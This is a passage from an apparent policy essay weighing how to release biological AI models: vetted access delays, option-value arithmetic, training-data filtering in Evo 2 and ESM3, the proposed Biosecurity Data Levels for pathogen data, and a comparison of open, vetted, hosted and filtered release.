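| CNIO, a Spanish cancer centre | 2 weeks for a reply, at most 4 for a decision | Published target |

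The Dutch figures come from the data statement in *Real-world clinical utility of tumor whole-genome sequencing in solid cancers*, and the Spanish ones from *Genomic and immune landscape of metastatic pheochromocytoma and paraganglioma*. The Spanish centre promises a fast decision, but approved users have only one month to get the data.

Much of the delay comes from lawyers and paperwork, not from judging whether an applicant is trustworthy. The University of California's lawyers had to review Treehouse's agreements, and one request for Canadian data needed approval from the Canadian Finance Ministry. *Genomic data sharing in research across Europe* reports that researchers who tried to combine cancer genomes from several European countries faced unclear procedures that required discussions with data owners, legal teams and other authorities. A standard contract for model weights could avoid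 some of this delay, and Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for one.

A hosted model with high fees could exclude poorer laboratories as effectively as a strict identity check. In the St. Jude case, Treehouse had to analyse the data on the host's own platform. Initial estimates put the cost at over $50,000 for just under 900 samples, before the company that ran the platform agreed to charge less.

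If a model has a two-year lead, a three-month wait for approval uses up an eighth of the time approved researchers could have benefited from it. Researchers who never get access lose far more. Suppose 5,000 researchers want a model and the developer approves 100 of them after three months. The 100 lose a total of 25 researcher-years of access, while the other 4,900 lose 9,800 over the two years. Giving those 4,900 another way to use the model, such as a cheap hosted service, would help much more than making decisions faster.

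### Why waiting can have a value of its own

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favour irreversible projects too strongly. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. If the owner develops it now and later learns that it was worth more untouched, the land cannot be restored. An owner who waits can still choose either way. This freedom has a value, often called option value, that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

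Publishing a model works the same way. Suppose a model has a two-year lead, and publishing it would give researchers 50 units of benefit a year. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it would do 500 units of net harm. Publishing today has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 units, so it looks worthwhile.

If a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, the developer could wait and publish only a harmless one. Waiting would have an expected value of 0.9 × 50 = 45 units, which is better by five units even though it gives up half the benefit of a harmless model. The advantage comes entirely from the testing, because without it the developer loses a year's benefit and faces the same gamble as before.

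A developer that sends out copies of the weights keeps this choice only until someone leaks one. If each user has a 0.1% chance of leaking a copy in a year (p = 0.001), the chance that the developer still has the choice after a year is about 90% with 100 users and under 1% with 5,000.

An important objection is that delaying medicines also causes irreversible loss, because a patient who dies this year can't benefit from a model released next year. Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, argue more generally that policy has concentrated on limiting risk and should also actively promote the benefits of biological AI. In the example above, raising the benefit from 50 to 60 units a year reverses the result, making publishing now worth 58 units and waiting worth 54.

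Option value therefore does not always favour caution. Only a developer that has waited can still reverse its decision, but if many lives depend on the research, a developer should not wait just to keep its options open.

How long a restriction would delay medicines is also uncertain. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, interviewed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, said that designing the COVID-19 vaccines on a computer was very fast, and that clinical trials, regulation and distribution took much longer. This suggests that a better design model would save less time than people hope. But if designers have to wait three months for access to the model, the trials will start three months later, even if the design step takes only two days.

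Hosted access answers the objection better, because medical researchers can use the model while others test it. Suppose that, in the first version of the example, the researchers get 40 of the 50 units in the first year through a hosted service, without causing harm. Waiting is then worth 85 units, more than twice the value of publishing immediately.

### Leaving the dangerous data out

Some developers have tried to publish a model without its most worrying abilities. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model that learned from 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants, out of the training data, but kept some others, such as those that infect bacteria. The Microbiologist reported that they then released everything openly, including the weights, code and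 training resources. EvolutionaryScale removed viral proteins from the training data for a version of ESM3.

The omissions had a clear effect. Pannu, who worked on Evo 2, told The Cognitive Revolution that the model's performance on the relevant tasks was "effectively random". When its developers prompted it for sequences of the omitted viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. ESM3 became noticeably worse on virus-related tests.

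ESM3 provides the cleaner comparison because EvolutionaryScale trained it both with and without the viral data. Evo 2 has no version trained with the viral data, so some of its weakness might come from the general difficulty of predicting how viruses behave, although it performed far better on other kinds of organism.

Evo 2 is still useful for some work on viruses. *ViroBench* (2026) tested models on classifying viruses and identifying their hosts, and the largest version of Evo 2 matched or beat some models that specialise in viruses. One possible reason is that the genomes of animals and other hosts contain remnants of ancient viruses, from which a model can learn indirectly. Leaving data out of training therefore may not remove all of a model's ability in that area. But classifying a virus is much easier than designing one, and BLAST, a long-established program that searches for similar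 sequences, also beat some of the AI models on certain tasks.

The effect may not last, since other researchers have already restored a modest part of Evo 2's missing ability by training it further.

Filtering also takes the same abilities away from people who would use them well. Even a trustworthy group designing a vaccine against one of the excluded viruses gets little help from Evo 2. The many biologists who study bacteria, crops or inherited disease lose almost nothing from the omission, and they get the weights without applying to anyone.

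### Biosecurity Data Levels

A filtered model stays weak for longer if the missing data are hard to get. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposes that governments and funders restrict access to a narrow class of new pathogen data. The proposal follows an appeal by more than 100 researchers to keep AI from helping to develop biological weapons, which they made after a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

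A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels. Their name imitates that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the levels do not correspond.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Everyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users under managed access |
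| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with an accredited identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
| 4 | How variants become more dangerous than known strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Users who have passed prior screening |

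At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work with the data in a secure research environment. Pannu, the *Science* article's senior author, guessed in the Cognitive Revolution interview that about 99% of biological data would stay at level 0, and that levels 3 and 4 would affect perhaps a few dozen laboratories or fewer. She had no firm numbers because nobody keeps a register of such datasets.

Her reason for restricting data instead of models is practical. Academic biologists are used to sharing models openly and building on one another's work, and she thinks controls on models would be very hard to introduce. But measuring what a virus does takes expensive laboratory work by experts. If only a few groups can produce the data, a government has fewer places to watch.

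The proposal would affect vetting mainly by lengthening the lead time, T, which makes careful hosting more worthwhile but a leak of the weights worse. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore say that nobody should export the raw weights of a model trained in a secure environment on high-hazard data. Carter and Butchello are less strict and would let a user with a suitable project download even a model in their highest risk class.

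The proposal would do little to stop people from adding back the data Evo 2 left out, because it covers only newly created data and many viral genomes are already public. It also assumes that dangerous abilities require laboratory measurements as well as genetic sequences. The companion paper concedes that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will survive and multiply, and that the levels will have to be revised if such models keep improving.

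They have tried to learn from the genomic schemes. NIH committees can take months to decide, researchers have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and an appeal is difficult or impossible. For pathogen data, they want an independent board to set clear rules, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. The rules would bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists. They admit the system will work in the long run only if other countries with major biological laboratories adopt similar rules.

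### The COVID-19 question

Turner (2026) considers in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* what effect these levels would have had in January 2020. Scientists openly shared the new virus's first genome on 10 January, and within weeks others were studying how its spike protein attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Turner thinks much of the spike protein research would have fallen into levels 3 and 4.

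Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. Turner doubts that an expert panel could have acted in time, since nobody knew in January how far the virus would spread. He supports the proposal overall, but wants an exception that does not depend on a committee's decision during an outbreak.

The waiting times for genomic data support his concern. A researcher who applied on 10 January and waited two to three months would have got access between 10 March and 10 April, around or after the pandemic declaration.

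Part of Pannu's interview, which took place shortly before Turner's article appeared, bears on his question. She said that vaccine designers could work so fast because earlier research on the related SARS virus had already shown them how important the spike protein was. If data of that kind had been restricted and held in a secure environment, vaccine groups that already had approval could have started using them immediately, which is a good reason to approve such groups before an outbreak. Advance approval does not help laboratories that become interested only when the outbreak begins, and there were many of those in early 2020.

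Lifting a restriction is also irreversible, so a panel might hesitate when speed matters most. It could instead give approved public health and vaccine laboratories immediate access at the first sign of an unusual outbreak, and decide later whether to publish the data in full. Early access would avoid most of the delay without giving the data to everyone.

### When each choice wins

The table compares the choices for a model that 5,000 researchers want to use and that has a two-year lead. Twenty of the developer's or host's staff can copy the weights, and each person who can copy them has a leak rate of 0.001.

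| Choice | Who can use the full model | Average weeks before strangers get it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Everyone | 0 | Malicious users get it immediately |
| Vetted download for 100 | 100 researchers | 92 | The other 4,900 go without |
| Vetted download for all | 5,000 researchers | 10 | Thousands of checks for little delay |
| Vetted hosted access for all | 5,000 researchers, through queries | 102 | Hosting bills and less freedom to examine the model |
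| Open release without the dangerous data | Nobody, unless the developer also hosts it | Depends on how soon someone restores the missing ability | Less help for research on the missing viruses |

Open release is better than vetted access when a model adds little to what people can already download, or when its lead is short. AlphaFold 3 kept most of its lead for only about four months. If approval had taken two to three months, as it often does for genomic data, vetted users would barely have started before anyone could download a substitute. Open release can also be better for a riskier model if enough people would benefit, because when users are equally careful, it is often best to give access to either none of them or all of them. Carter and Butchello recommend open release for their lowest risk level, and Özcan and colleagues recommend it for most AI models.

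Vetted downloads make sense only for a handful of laboratories that would gain a great deal from holding the weights, cannot do the same work through a host, and can keep the leak rate very low. Özcan and colleagues argue for downloads by credentialed researchers, and Carter and Butchello allow them for specific projects. Neither proposal limits the number of users, which most affects how long the weights stay out of public hands. A developer that expects thousands of applications should choose between hosting the model and publishing the weights.

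Hosted access is usually best for a dangerous model that is unlikely to have a public equivalent for a long time, provided that most users need the model's answers rather than its weights and somebody pays for the service. Carter and Butchello favour it partly because it reaches biologists who could not run a downloaded model. Feldman and colleagues want institutions to vouch for the users. Benjamin Trump and colleagues support restricted access as a temporary measure with a clear end. A clear end matters because once an equivalent model is public, the host is paying for checks that no longer protect anyone.

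Leaving data out is the better choice when the dangerous ability depends on a small body of data that outsiders cannot easily obtain and most users do not need. Pannu defends this approach, and Evo 2's developers adopted it so that they could publish everything else. In Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, Anthony Costa, a director at NVIDIA, praises the broad release for helping scientists around the world fight disease. A developer can also publish the filtered model for everyone and host the full one for the few groups that study the viruses left out. This requires training two models, as EvolutionaryScale did with ESM3, but most biologists never have to apply for access.
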